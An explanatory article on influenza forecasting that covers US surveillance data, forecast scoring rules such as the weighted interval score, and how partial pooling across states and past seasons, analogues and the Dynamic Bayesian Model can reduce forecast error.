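# Sharing information across places and seasons in disease forecasting

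## What is forecast, and what can be shared

Disease forecasting means estimating how much illness a population will have over the coming weeks or months, normally with a measure of uncertainty. Hospitals and health departments use forecasts to prepare for a surge of patients and to plan measures such as vaccination campaigns. Researchers have often tested forecasting methods on seasonal influenza, because it returns every winter in temperate countries and the United States has many years of weekly records of it. Since 2013, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a public challenge called FluSight, in which research teams submit flu forecasts every week of the season and CDC later scores them against what happened.

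To forecast disease in one place, a forecaster can fit an isolated model, which uses only that place's data, or a model that also uses data from other places. Either kind of model can also use data from past seasons.

US flu activity usually begins to rise in October and most often peaks between December and February. At the end of November, someone forecasting flu in Montana therefore has only a few weeks of data from the new season, mostly from before activity has risen much. Montana also has few people, so each weekly figure is based on few patients. Data from Idaho, the rest of the country and the last ten winters might help.

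### The data

The longest-running series measures influenza-like illness (ILI). According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, about 4,000 outpatient providers report each week how many patients they saw and how many had a fever of at least 100°F with a cough or sore throat. ILI is the percentage of patients who had these symptoms. Before the 2021–22 season, CDC excluded patients whose symptoms had a known cause other than flu, and most of the research on sharing uses data from that period.

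ILI counts symptoms, so other respiratory viruses raise it too. The ILI percentage also depends on how many people go to the doctor for other reasons. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, found that these other visits drop around holidays, which pushes the percentage up even if no more people have flu. Thanksgiving, in late November, can produce a jump that looks like the start of the flu season.

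A more specific measure, ILI+, multiplies ILI by the share of laboratory tests that are positive for influenza. If 3% of visits are for ILI and 20% of tests are positive, ILI+ is 0.6%, or six flu patients per thousand visits. Other viruses largely cancel out of the product, so *Biases in Routine Influenza Surveillance Indicators Used to Monitor Infection Incidence* recommends ILI+ over ILI for following the trend in infections. Test results are often available only for a wider area, and *Comparison of Filtering Methods for the Modeling and Retrospective Forecasting* multiplied ILI estimates for single cities by the positive share for the surrounding region. An isolated model, which uses only one city's ILI+, may therefore contain some information from neighboring areas.

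The third measure is the weekly number of hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed flu. It is closer to what a hospital planner wants to know, but its records cover a much shorter period.

US figures come at three nested levels: states, the ten regions of the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the nation. Montana, for example, is in Region 8 with Colorado, Utah, Wyoming and the Dakotas. CDC computes regional and national ILI as population-weighted averages of the state figures. Forecasts for the three levels are called coherent if they are related by the same weighted averages.

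States differ a great deal in their usual level of influenza-like illness (ILI). *Multiscale influenza forecasting* (Osthus and Moran, 2021) puts Montana's average ILI at about 20% of the national average, and the averages for Puerto Rico and the District of Columbia at about 250%. Some of this gap may come from differences in the mix of clinics that report. A forecaster has to rescale another state's ILI percentage before using it for Montana.

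### Late numbers, and numbers that change

Providers report by the Tuesday after a week ends, and CDC publishes the data that Friday. When FluSight used ILI, forecasts were due the following Monday. The "one week ahead" forecast was therefore for a week that had already ended, and the "two weeks ahead" forecast was for the week in progress.

The published figure then changes as late reports arrive. For HHS Region 2 (New York, New Jersey and the Caribbean territories) in the third week of 2015, CDC first reported ILI of 6.2%, then 5.6% a week later, and eventually 5.0%, according to Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017) in *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*. Revisions can reach 25% in either direction and continue for 40 weeks, according to *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends*. Brooks and colleagues found that first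 reports tend to be too low early in the season and too high late in it, so a forecaster who does not correct November's numbers will tend to predict a peak that is too low and too late.

Hospital data have the same problem. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), which covers data up to November 28, 2026, lists 35 states and territories where fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported for the latest week. They include Montana and the four states that border it: Idaho, Wyoming, North Dakota and South Dakota.

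Revisions can also spoil a comparison between models. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, re-examined a result in which a Google system appeared to beat CDC's combined COVID-19 forecast by 11% for the 2024/25 season. The Google forecasts were retrospective and used the final, corrected data, while the CDC forecasts dated from the time and used whatever was available. Where the latest data point had changed by 1% or less, the two were level. Where it had changed by more than a quarter, the Google system's error was 31% lower. (A revised version did go on to top the rankings in real time the next season.)

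Many tests of sharing are retrospective too. If both models in a test use final data, neither gets the unfair advantage that Bracher and Funk describe, but the test may still overstate the benefit of sharing. Final figures from Idaho and Wyoming are probably a better guide to Montana than the incomplete ones a forecaster would have had in November. The test could also understate the benefit, since neighboring states are most useful when Montana's own latest number is bad.

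### Targets and the history of FluSight

For its first several seasons FluSight asked for seven quantities, all based on ILI. Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, give the definitions:

- ILI one, two, three and four weeks after the latest published figure (four targets).
- Onset, the first week in which ILI reaches a baseline and then stays there for three consecutive weeks.
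- Peak week, the week with the highest ILI of the season.
- Peak intensity, the ILI percentage in that week.

CDC sets each region's baseline by averaging its ILI over weeks with little flu in recent seasons and adding two standard deviations. For 2025–26 the baseline was 2.7% in Montana's region, 4.5% in Region 2 and 3.1% for the nation.

Teams had to give probabilities as well as a best guess. For ILI, they divided the possible values into bins 0.1 percentage points wide and assigned a probability to each. The challenge at first covered the nation and the ten regions, and CDC added states in the 2017/18 season.

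The pandemic ended this arrangement. ILI became harder to interpret because people changed when and why they went to the doctor, and because COVID-19 produces the same symptoms. At the same time, a new federal system began to collect flu admissions from hospitals in every state, and reporting became mandatory in February 2022. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis et al., 2024) describes how FluSight moved to weekly admissions in the 2021–22 season. Teams that had been able to train on a decade or more of ILI now had almost no past seasons of the new measure, which makes data from other states (or from the old ILI series) more attractive.

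The 2025–26 rules in CDC's *FluSight forecast hub* kept weekly hospital admissions in each state and the nation as the main target. Optional targets included peak week, peak size and the share of emergency department visits due to flu. The rules no longer included season onset or the ten regions.

### How forecasts are scored

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecaster who gave 50% to the correct bin scores log(0.5), or −0.69, and one who gave it 10% scores −2.30. Higher scores are better. The score is proper, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

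CDC considered it too strict to count only the exact bin, since no official would act differently on 3.1% than on 3.2%. Until the 2018/19 season, FluSight therefore used a multibin version, which added up the probability of every bin within 0.5 percentage points of the observed ILI, or within one week of the observed onset or peak. This made the score improper. *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) gives an example. Suppose a forecaster believes the peak is equally likely in weeks 3, 4 and 5. An honest forecast has an expected score of −0.27. If she claims to be certain of week 4, her expected score is a perfect 0, because every outcome she thinks possible is within a week of it.

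Bracher then applied the trick to real national forecasts from Los Alamos National Laboratory for 2016/17, which raised their average score for the one-week-ahead target from −0.30 to −0.19. He doubted that any team had done this on purpose, but a team that tunes its model to the score could do it without noticing. CDC switched to a proper score in 2019/20. Much of the evidence on sharing dates from before the switch, and a small advantage on the multibin score is somewhat suspect unless the proper score also shows it.

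Hospital admissions have no natural set of bins, because a busy week might mean 40 patients in one state and 2,000 in another. Teams now submit quantiles, and CDC uses the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out. Take an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α. Its score is its width, u − l, plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which y falls outside it. The WIS combines K such intervals with the median m:

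WIS = [ ½ |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × (interval score) ] ÷ (K + ½)

Lower is better. Suppose a forecast for Montana has a median of 40 admissions, a 50% interval of 30 to 50 and a 90% interval of 15 to 80, and hospitals then report 60. The median is off by 20, which contributes 10. The 50% interval has a width of 20 and misses by 10, so it scores 20 + 4 × 10 = 60, and its weight of 0.25 turns this into 15. The 90% interval contains the outcome and scores only its width, 65, which its weight of 0.05 turns into 3.25. The total is 28.25, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 11.3. Here is how that forecast compares with two more confident ones that have the same median:

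| Forecast | 50% interval | 90% interval | WIS if 40 admissions | WIS if 60 admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 30–50 | 15–80 | 3.3 | 11.3 |
| Narrow | 36–44 | 30–50 | 1.2 | 15.6 |
| Single number | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

For a single number the WIS is just the absolute error. Confidence pays when the forecast is right and costs when it is wrong.

The WIS and the logarithmic score can rank models differently. The WIS depends on how far the forecast was from the outcome, while the logarithmic score depends only on the probability the forecast gave to that outcome. Bracher, Ray and colleagues give an example with 190 observed admissions, in which a wide forecast centered on 60 gets the better logarithmic score and a narrower one centered on 80 gets the better WIS.

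The WIS is also measured in patients, so large states dominate a plain average over states. A method that improves forecasts for Montana but not for California could look useless. Mathis and colleagues checked for this by repeating their evaluation on the logarithms of the counts, and the same five models ranked highest in each season.

### Why a state is harder than the nation

Suppose the true share of ILI visits in a state is 2% and does not change. If clinics see 1,000 patients a week, chance alone will move the reported share by 0.8 percentage points or more from one week to the next about a fifth of the time. A forecaster could easily mistake a rise of that size for the start of the season. With 100,000 patients a week, the typical chance movement is only about 0.06 points.

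Real ILI data are consistent with this arithmetic. Osthus and Moran measured how much ILI jumps from week to week and found that this volatility was greatest for states, lower for regions and lowest for the nation. It fell steadily as the number of patients rose.

Forecasts are less accurate as a result. One of the two models compared fits each place separately, though it does use past seasons. Its skill was 0.426 for the nation, 0.383 for regions and 0.337 for states, where skill is the average probability (a geometric mean) it gave to values close enough to the truth to count under the multibin rule. The other model, Dante, forecasts all the states jointly and also did worst on states.

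Outside data can help the forecaster judge how much of this week's figure for Montana was random, but it cannot predict the random part of next week's figure.

### What a forecast can take from elsewhere

Many forecasting models start from the susceptible-infectious-recovered (SIR) model. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infectious and R who have recovered and are immune. People move between the groups at these rates:

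dS/dt = −βSI/N  
dI/dt = βSI/N − γI  
dR/dt = γI

Here β is the rate at which an infectious person passes the disease on when everyone is susceptible, and γ is the rate of recovery. Infections grow as long as βS/N is larger than γ. Each new infection uses up a susceptible person, so S falls until βS/N equals γ, when infections peak. In November, Montana's own data show little beyond the early growth rate, βS/N − γ, so forecasters cannot yet use them to distinguish a high β with few susceptible people from a low β with many. Both can give the same early rise, but the larger pool of susceptible people leads to a larger epidemic.

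A forecaster can borrow **parameters or typical curves**. Past winters and other states give a range of plausible values for β and the number of susceptible people or, in a purely statistical model, a usual shape for the season, including the Thanksgiving jump. The forecaster might use the average directly, or use partial pooling, which is a compromise between the average and Montana's own data. Neither approach needs other states' data from the current season.

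**Current observations from other places** provide different information because they indicate what kind of season this is. Osthus and Moran found that in the mild 2015/16 season ILI was below the state's own average in 42 of 53 places (states, territories and New York City), and in the severe 2017/18 season it was above average in 47 of 53. High flu activity across most of the country in late November is therefore a reason to raise the forecast for Montana. This does not require assuming that anyone carried the virus there, because the states may share a strain or a cold spell.

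A **modelled flow of infection** does make that assumption. In a metapopulation model, each place has its own S, I and R, and people in one place can catch the disease from people in another. The infection pressure on Montana changes from βI/N to β times a weighted sum of I/N over all places, where each weight is the share of Montanans' contact that is with people from that place. The table of weights is called a mobility matrix, and modelers fill it in from distances or commuter counts. The links between places probably matter most early on, when a few imported cases can start an outbreak, and less once most infections in Montana come from other Montanans.

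In practice a single model often does several of these things at once, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. Osthus and Moran cite earlier flu models with links based on commuting, on distance and on patterns in the data, and say that all of them support sharing across places. But a model with commuter links also uses the other states' current numbers, which an isolated model lacks, so if the linked model forecasts better, the commuting data may not be the reason. Testing whether the commuting data helped would require keeping the other states' data in the model and removing or scrambling the commuter links.

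## Why borrowing from other places and seasons can reduce error

Suppose a forecaster wants to know how high flu usually peaks in one state. Over the last four winters the state's peak ILI averaged 6%, while the average for all states was 4%. The state may really have higher peaks than most, or it may just have had a couple of bad winters. The forecaster has three options:

- **No pooling** takes the state's own average, 6%.
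- **Complete pooling** takes the average of all states, 4%, and uses it for every state.
- **Partial pooling** takes a value in between, which depends on how much data the state has and how much states really differ.

The choice is a trade-off between bias and variance. The state's own average is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, but it has a high variance because it uses only four winters. Another four winters could easily have given 5% or 7%. The average of all states has a lower variance because it uses far more data, but it is biased for any state that is not typical.

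The textbook chapter *Multilevel linear models* illustrates this with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. In a survey of 919 houses in 85 Minnesota counties, Lac Qui Parle County had the highest average radon level, but only two of its houses were surveyed. When each county's estimate uses only its own data (no pooling), the counties with the fewest surveyed houses tend to look the most extreme. Complete pooling gives every county the same estimate, so it can't identify the dangerous ones.

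Gelman (2004), in *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, tested all three options on these data by removing one house at a time and predicting it from the rest. The typical error, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.86 with no pooling, 0.84 with complete pooling and 0.79 with partial pooling. When he removed whole counties instead, the error was 0.50 with complete pooling and 0.40 with partial pooling, while no pooling could not be used because it cannot predict a county without data. The partial-pooling model also used the uranium content of each county's soil, which probably explains much of its advantage there, since without such information the best guess for an unmeasured county is close to the overall average.

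### The weight on a state's own average

Let θ be the state's true usual peak and ȳ the average of its last n peaks. Peaks within the state vary between seasons with variance σ², so ȳ misses θ by an error with variance σ²/n. The true usual peaks of different states vary around their mean μ with variance τ², so μ misses θ by an error with variance τ². Partial pooling combines the two as wȳ + (1 − w)μ. If the errors are independent, the expected squared error of the combination is

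w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

This is smallest when wσ²/n = (1 − w)τ², which gives

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

*Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (Lindley and Smith, 1972) derives the same weights using Bayesian methods, assuming that both kinds of variation are normally distributed and that nothing is known about μ in advance.

Suppose τ is 1 percentage point and σ is 2. With four winters of data, σ²/n is 1 and w is 0.5, so the estimate for the state is 5%. With 16 winters w rises to 0.8 and the estimate to 5.6%. The table shows the typical error of each option in percentage points, if the forecaster knows μ, τ and σ:

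| Winters of data | w | Estimate | Error, no pooling | Error, complete pooling | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 4.4% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 5.6% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

With four winters of data, the state's own average and the average of all states are equally informative. In general, knowing the distribution of the group provides as much information as σ²/τ² local observations, which is four winters here and about five houses in the radon survey.

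The gain in an actual forecast is much smaller than the gain shown in the table. Next winter's peak will vary around the state's usual peak with a standard deviation of 2, and a better estimate of the usual peak does not reduce that variation. With four winters of data, partial pooling reduces the expected squared error for next winter's peak from 4 + 1 = 5 to 4 + 0.5 = 4.5. The typical error falls from 2.24 to 2.12, or about 5%. Even when pooling works as intended, a comparison of forecasts may show only a small improvement.

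Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024), in *Forecasting with panel data*, worked out the same trade-off for regression forecasts of many economic series. The squared error always includes unavoidable noise. Fitting a separate model to each series adds estimation error, which shrinks as the history gets longer. Using one model for all series instead adds an error that depends on how much the series really differ, and this error does not shrink with more data. Separate models are therefore at least as good on average once histories are long enough.

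In forecasts of house prices in 362 US metropolitan areas, complete pooling had an average squared error 8% lower than separate models, which were the worst method in more than half of the areas. In forecasts of consumer prices in 187 categories, complete pooling was the best method for 20% of the categories and the worst for 40%. An empirical Bayes method, which is partial pooling with the weights estimated from the data, beat separate models for 98% of the categories and was never the worst.

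### The argument for pooling flu data

The argument has four premises:

1. A place's own data are few and noisy.
2. Places are alike in the respect that matters for the forecast.
3. The forecaster can estimate how alike they are.
4. The errors in different places are at least partly independent.

Each of them is sometimes false.

### Few and noisy local data

Small places can have little disease data of their own. *Local Variations in Spatial Synchrony of Influenza Epidemics* covers 186 weeks of flu-season records from Pennsylvania's 67 counties. Allegheny County, which contains Pittsburgh, had at least one case in 141 of those weeks, while the much smaller Cameron County had one in only 11.

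Regional data can be noisy too. *Demonstrating the Use of High-Volume Electronic Medical Claims Data* compared the CDC's measure of influenza-like illness (ILI) with one built from medical claims. Two good measures of a season's severity should largely agree on which seasons were bad, but the correlation between these two across seasons averaged only 0.52, and ranged from 0.09 to 0.92 depending on the region.

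In the extreme case, a place has no recorded cases. Fong, James and Lee (2025), in *Learning from Neighbors with PHIBP*, modeled 36 of the less common infectious diseases in California's 58 counties. If a county has never reported a disease, an estimate from its own data alone would be zero, which is too low if the disease is merely rare there. Their hierarchical model, fitted to data from 2001–2014, predicted some cases in such counties for 2015–2023, and many of the counties later reported some. They compared two versions of the pooled model with each other, not with a model of each county alone, so the size of the gain from pooling is unknown.

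Borrowing helps little where local data are plentiful, but whether they are plentiful depends on what the forecaster is estimating. California sees so many patients that chance hardly affects its ILI for any one week, and data from other states can do little to improve that figure. But when the forecaster is estimating what a typical winter looks like, the sample size is the number of winters. California has had no more winters than Wyoming, so it is nearly as short of data for this purpose.

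### Places that are alike

Lindley and Smith used exchangeability to make the idea of likeness precise. A set of quantities is exchangeable if shuffling their labels would not change what the forecaster believes about them before seeing the data. For peak ILI, this means the forecaster has no reason to expect a higher peak in one named state than in another.

Their example was a field trial of crop varieties. If some are controls and the rest are experimental, the whole set is not exchangeable, though each of the two groups might be. Similarly, a forecaster who knows that Puerto Rico's ILI is usually far above the national figure should not pull its estimate toward the average of all states. The forecaster could first divide each place's ILI by its own long-run average and then pool the results.

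Places can also be alike in some ways but not others. *Seasonal Synchronization of Influenza in the United States Older Adult Population* found that all states peak within four weeks of each other in a typical season. Pooling the timing of the peak is therefore safer than pooling its height.

Pooling places that are not alike does surprisingly little harm to accuracy across the group as a whole. In 1961 James and Stein published a rule for shrinkage, or pulling each estimate toward a common value. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, explain that with at least three quantities, and independent normal errors of equal and known variance, the rule has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, *whatever the true values are*. (A version that pulls toward the group's own average needs at least four.) This is possible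 because the rule uses the data to set w, the weight on each separate average. If the averages are very far apart, w is close to 1 and the rule barely changes them.

But the gain also nearly vanishes when the states' true values differ widely. With fifty states, σ²/n equal to 1, and true values that have a standard deviation of 1, the formula in Efron and Morris guarantees a cut of at least 45% in expected total squared error. If the standard deviation is 5, the guaranteed cut is only about 3%.

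The guarantee also covers only the total error, so individual estimates can get worse. Efron and Morris took the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and predicted each player's average for the rest of the season. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 (on a scale where chance variation is 1). The shrunken estimate was closer than the player's own early average for 15 of the 18 players and further away for three.

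One of the three was Roberto Clemente, who had started the season at .400. The method lowered his estimate to .290, but he went on to hit .346. Efron and Morris already knew from earlier years that he was an exceptional hitter, so he was not exchangeable with the others. In theory, shrinkage can multiply the expected squared error for one atypical member of a group of k by up to about k/4, which is more than 12 for fifty states. They suggested limiting how far the method may move any one estimate. This gave .351 for Clemente, but the stricter of the two limits they tried produced a somewhat larger total error for all 18 players than unlimited shrinkage.

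Something similar may have happened with flu. Dante, the joint model of Osthus and Moran, did better overall than the single-place model it was compared with, but worse in Kentucky, Wyoming and Puerto Rico. Puerto Rico may well be atypical, but chance is hard to rule out for the other two.

### Estimating how alike they are

The forecaster does not know τ², but can estimate it. If every state has n winters of data and the errors are independent, the variance between the states' averages should be τ² + σ²/n. The forecaster can estimate σ² from the year-to-year variation within states, then subtract σ²/n from the observed variance between the averages to estimate τ². In the baseball data, the players' early averages varied only about 12% more than chance would produce, so the method gave each player's own record a weight of 0.21.

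When places have different amounts of data, partial pooling gives less weight to the estimates from places with less data. Efron and Morris showed this with blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest rate was 29% above what its age distribution would predict, but with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The second city was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points. Partial pooling changed the estimates to 3.5% and 19%, which moved the first city well down the ranking.

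The estimate of τ does not have to be very accurate. Lindley and Smith showed that partial pooling has a lower average squared error than no pooling as long as the actual variance between places is less than 2τ² + σ²/n, where τ is the standard deviation the forecaster assumed. In the example with four winters, this limit is 2 + 1 = 3, so a forecaster who assumes that the standard deviation between states is 1 still gains on average if the true value is 1.7.

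A bigger problem is a season unlike any in the data. In 2009 a new flu virus caused its main US wave in the fall, months before a forecaster relying on past winters would have expected the peak. If those winters had all peaked at about the same time, a hierarchical model would have estimated a small variance between seasons and put a lot of weight on their average, so its forecast would have been wrong and shown too little uncertainty. Osthus and Moran say that Dante would not be particularly useful in an emerging outbreak, because it relies on patterns learned from past flu seasons.

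### Errors that are partly independent

Averaging across many states removes errors that make the numbers too high in some states and too low in others, but not an error that all the states share. For example, the Thanksgiving jump in ILI inflates the numbers across the whole country, so their average is inflated too. The method for estimating τ² cannot detect this kind of error, because a shift common to every state leaves the differences between them unchanged.

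Real differences between winters have the same effect. The table above treats the states' errors as independent, but if the last four winters were mild nationwide, the average of all states is too low as well. Suppose half of the variance between seasons is common to all states. With τ = 1, σ = 2 and n = 4, partial pooling then reduces the expected squared error of the state's usual peak from 1 to only 0.83, instead of 0.5. Pooling states still helps show how this state differs from the others, but it would take more winters to establish whether the last four were typical.

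### Fifty states are not fifty seasons

How much is one winter's data from fifty states worth? Clinical researchers have a formula for this, because patients of the same doctor tend to resemble each other. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, describe a trial in which four doctors each recruited 32 patients. If n observations in a cluster have a correlation of ρ with each other, they carry as much information about the overall average as this many independent ones:

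n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of total variance that lies between clusters. In the trial, ρ was only 0.017, but that reduced the effective sample size from 128 patients to 84 and the chance of detecting a real effect from 80% to 61%.

For flu, the cluster is a winter and its members are the states. The correlation is much higher. For example, the winter of 2015/16 was mild in most of the country, and the winter of 2017/18 was severe. *Modeling and Statistical Analysis of the Spatio-Temporal Patterns of Seasonal Influenza* found a similar pattern in Israel, where the flu curves of cities resembled each other far more within a year than the national curves did between years. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, fifty states in one winter provide as much information as 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.5), or about two, independent observations. Splitting the country into 3,000 counties with the same correlation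 would not help, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two. Ten winters would provide about twenty observations, if the winters are independent of each other.

A model trained on flu data from fifty states over ten winters has 500 curves, but only ten examples of a winter. It may learn a lot about how states differ and very little about how bad a winter can get. This applies to both hierarchical models and the jointly trained machine-learning models discussed in a later section.

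Correlation between states helps when forecasting the current winter, because data from all fifty states give a far better estimate of what they share than data from one state.

The correlation also affects significance tests. Suppose a researcher compares two models on fifty states over 30 weeks, which gives 1,500 differences in score. If one model handles an early peak better, it will probably score better in most states at once. With a correlation of 0.5 between states, the true standard error of the average difference is about five times (the square root of 25.5) the one calculated by assuming independence. An average difference that seems to be five standard errors from zero is then only about one standard error away, which could easily be due to chance. This matters for interpreting the significance tests of travel networks in New York, which a later section covers.

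Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, compared the OECD's and the IMF's economic growth forecasts for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. Shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis hit many countries together, so the differences between the two organizations' errors were strongly correlated across countries. They developed tests that allow for correlation both between places and over time, and found little difference in accuracy between the two organizations.

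A cruder check is to count the winters in which each model did better. If two models are equally good and winters are independent, a given model has a 1 in 128 chance of doing better in seven winters out of seven. Doing better in five out of seven is not strong evidence, however many states are in the data.

### Early warning is a different gain

The statistical gain described so far comes from using other places to estimate something they share with the place being forecast, and it doesn't require any place to be ahead of another. Early warning does require one place to lead another in time, reliably enough for the forecaster to act on it.

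Two places can have closely matched epidemics even if neither consistently has them first. *Influenza Epidemics in the United States, France, and Australia, 1972–1997* compared the peak weeks of 26 flu seasons. The median gap between the American and French peaks was half a week, and only two of 100,000 random shuffles of the peak weeks produced a match as close. But the United States peaked first in 11 seasons, France in 13, and they tied in two. French data could therefore help an American forecaster estimate when flu usually peaks, but could not regularly give early warning of a peak.

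Within the United States, *Seasonal Synchronization* found that influenza peaks over 13 seasons came earliest in Nevada, Utah and California and latest in Rhode Island, New Hampshire and Maine, with Nevada peaking an average of 3.7 weeks before Maine. For early warning, this order must also hold in most individual winters. *The Geographic Synchrony of Seasonal Influenza* (Schanzer, Langley and colleagues, 2011) concluded that an alert system covering Canada and the United States would require the relative timing and direction of spread to be consistent. The lead must also be longer than the reporting delay, so with ILI data, a place that was half a week ahead gave no usable notice.

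With a long enough local history, w approaches 1 and the statistical gain from other states' past seasons disappears. The gain from early warning would remain, because even a century of Maine's own records would not show that flu had arrived early in Nevada this year. Early warning can also work when the two states have different peaks, as long as the delay between them is stable.

A researcher can partly separate the statistical gains from those of early warning by giving a model other states' past seasons but not their current data. Any improvement over a model that uses only one state's data is then purely statistical. If adding the other states' current data improves the forecast further, that still does not prove early warning, because states where cases rise at the same time also make it easier to identify the kind of winter from noisy data. To prove early warning, the researcher would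 have to show that earlier figures from the state where cases rise first improve the forecast even when the model already has the latest figures from everywhere else.

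## Using past seasons to forecast the current one

The methods below combine past seasons with the current season's data, which a forecast of the same average season every year would ignore. They differ mainly in what they take from earlier winters, which ranges from stretches of a few weeks to whole-season curves.

### The method of analogues

The simplest approach is to look for times when flu was behaving as it is now and see what happened next. This is the method of analogues, which Viboud and colleagues took from weather forecasting and applied to French flu data in 2003. Sentiweb's *Prédiction des incidences par la méthode des analogues* (2018) describes the version that France's network of reporting doctors used for ILI and acute diarrhea:

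1. Take the incidence in the latest five weeks.
2. Measure how far it is from every five-week stretch in the historical record, for example by adding up the squared differences.
3. Keep the closest stretches.
4. For each of the next three weeks, average the values that followed those stretches, giving more weight to closer matches (the weight is one divided by the distance).

Here is an example with three weeks instead of five. Suppose ILI has been 1.0%, 1.3% and 1.7%. The closest stretch on record is 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, followed by 2.0, and the next closest is 1.1, 1.4 and 1.9, followed by 2.6. Their distances are 0.02 and 0.06, so the first gets three times the weight of the second. The forecast for next week is 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 2.6, or 2.15%.

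The method of analogues can match weeks from December in one season with weeks from February in another, so it still works when the season is early or late. *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting* (Murph, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the original test, on French data from 1984 to 2002, analogues beat linear regressions on recent weeks, especially when epidemics came at irregular times.

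Because the method averages past values, it can never forecast a value above the highest on record. The 2003 version also gave no range of uncertainty. Five weeks of slow growth in November can look similar in mild and severe winters, so a good match is weak evidence about the eventual peak. More data can help find matches, and a later section covers analogues pooled across neighborhoods.

### Reshaping whole seasons

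A past season may have had the right shape but come two weeks later, or peaked at 6% instead of 4%. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2015), in *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework*, made such seasons usable by shifting and stretching them. "Empirical Bayes" here means that past data determine the prior, which is the set of possibilities the forecaster starts from. To generate one possible curve for the current season, the method

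- picks the smoothed curve of one past season at random,
- moves it so that the peak falls in a random week within the historical range, roughly late December to early March,
- rescales it so that the peak has a random height, between roughly 2% and 8% for the nation,
- stretches or squeezes it in time around the peak by up to 25%, and
- adds random weekly noise of a size seen in some past season.

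The rescaling applies to the height above CDC's baseline. If the baseline is 2% and the peak is lowered from 6% to 4%, a week at 5% becomes 2 + (5 − 2) × (4 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 3.5%.

The method generates many such curves and weights each one by how well it fits the season so far. The weighted curves together form the forecast. For example, the probability of a peak in the first week of February is the share of the total weight on curves that peak that week. Each region's forecast uses only that region's own past, so the method shares information across seasons but not across regions.

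Early in the season, nearly every curve fits the data so far. For example, the national forecast for early December 2013 gave a 90% interval of 2.4% to 7.5% for peak height, barely narrower than the historical range.

Later the opposite problem can occur, with the forecast relying too heavily on one past season. When ILI jumped to a peak around New Year 2014, the curves that fitted best were mostly versions of the 2006–07 season. That season had a bump at the holidays and its main peak in early February, so the method kept predicting a second peak, which never came. Brooks and colleagues call this "latching". They found it less common when the method had more past seasons to use, and it would have been much worse without the shifting and stretching.

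Shifting whole curves in time also moves features that should stay tied to the calendar, such as the Thanksgiving jump. In 2013, ILI rose from 1.7% to 2.1% at Thanksgiving, passing the national onset threshold of 2%, even though the number of ILI patients fell from 14,995 to 13,909. If the method moves a past season three weeks later, this jump falls in mid-December.

### The Dynamic Bayesian Model

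Osthus, Gattiker and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy*, separated the course of the epidemic from patterns that recur at the same time each year. They first fitted an SIR curve to national ILI in each of 16 seasons. The curves had roughly the right shape but were wrong at the same times every year. In all 16 seasons, for example, ILI was higher in the last week of December than in the week after. In many seasons, ILI then rose again to a later peak, which an SIR curve cannot reproduce because it rises and falls only once.

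Their Dynamic Bayesian Model (DBM) therefore describes the true ILI share π in week t of season j as the sum of three parts:

logit(π<sub>j,t</sub>) = logit(I<sub>j,t</sub>) + μ<sub>t</sub> + δ<sub>j,t</sub>

The logit of a share p is log(p/(1 − p)). Adding a fixed amount to the logit multiplies a small percentage by a roughly fixed factor. If μ is 0.2 in some week, adding it turns 2% into 2.4% and 5% into 6.0%.

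The SIR curve, I<sub>j,t</sub>, represents the season's epidemic. The transmission rate and the number of susceptible people cannot both be estimated from ILI alone, so the model fixes the susceptible share at 90% at the start of the season. The priors for the other parameters come from the curves fitted to past seasons.

**The common departure, μ<sub>t</sub>,** has one value for each week of the year and is the same in every season. It captures the holiday bump and any other regular gap between the SIR curve and the data.

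**The season-specific departure, δ<sub>j,t</sub>,** takes up what is left.

Reported ILI then varies randomly around π, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 percentage points when π is 3%.

Both departures change gradually from week to week, but the model builds them backwards from the last week of the season, in late May:

μ<sub>t</sub> = μ<sub>t+1</sub> + noise  
δ<sub>j,t</sub> = α<sub>j</sub>δ<sub>j,t+1</sub> + noise

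Forecasters know more about the end of a season than about its middle. ILI always returns to a low level by late May, so in October it is easier to predict May than December. The model sets δ in the final week to cancel the SIR curve exactly, so μ alone determines that week's forecast, which is about 1%. Every possible path must run from the latest observation to near that value, which rules out many extreme paths. The factor α<sub>j</sub>, which lies between 0 and 1, pulls δ toward zero in earlier weeks.

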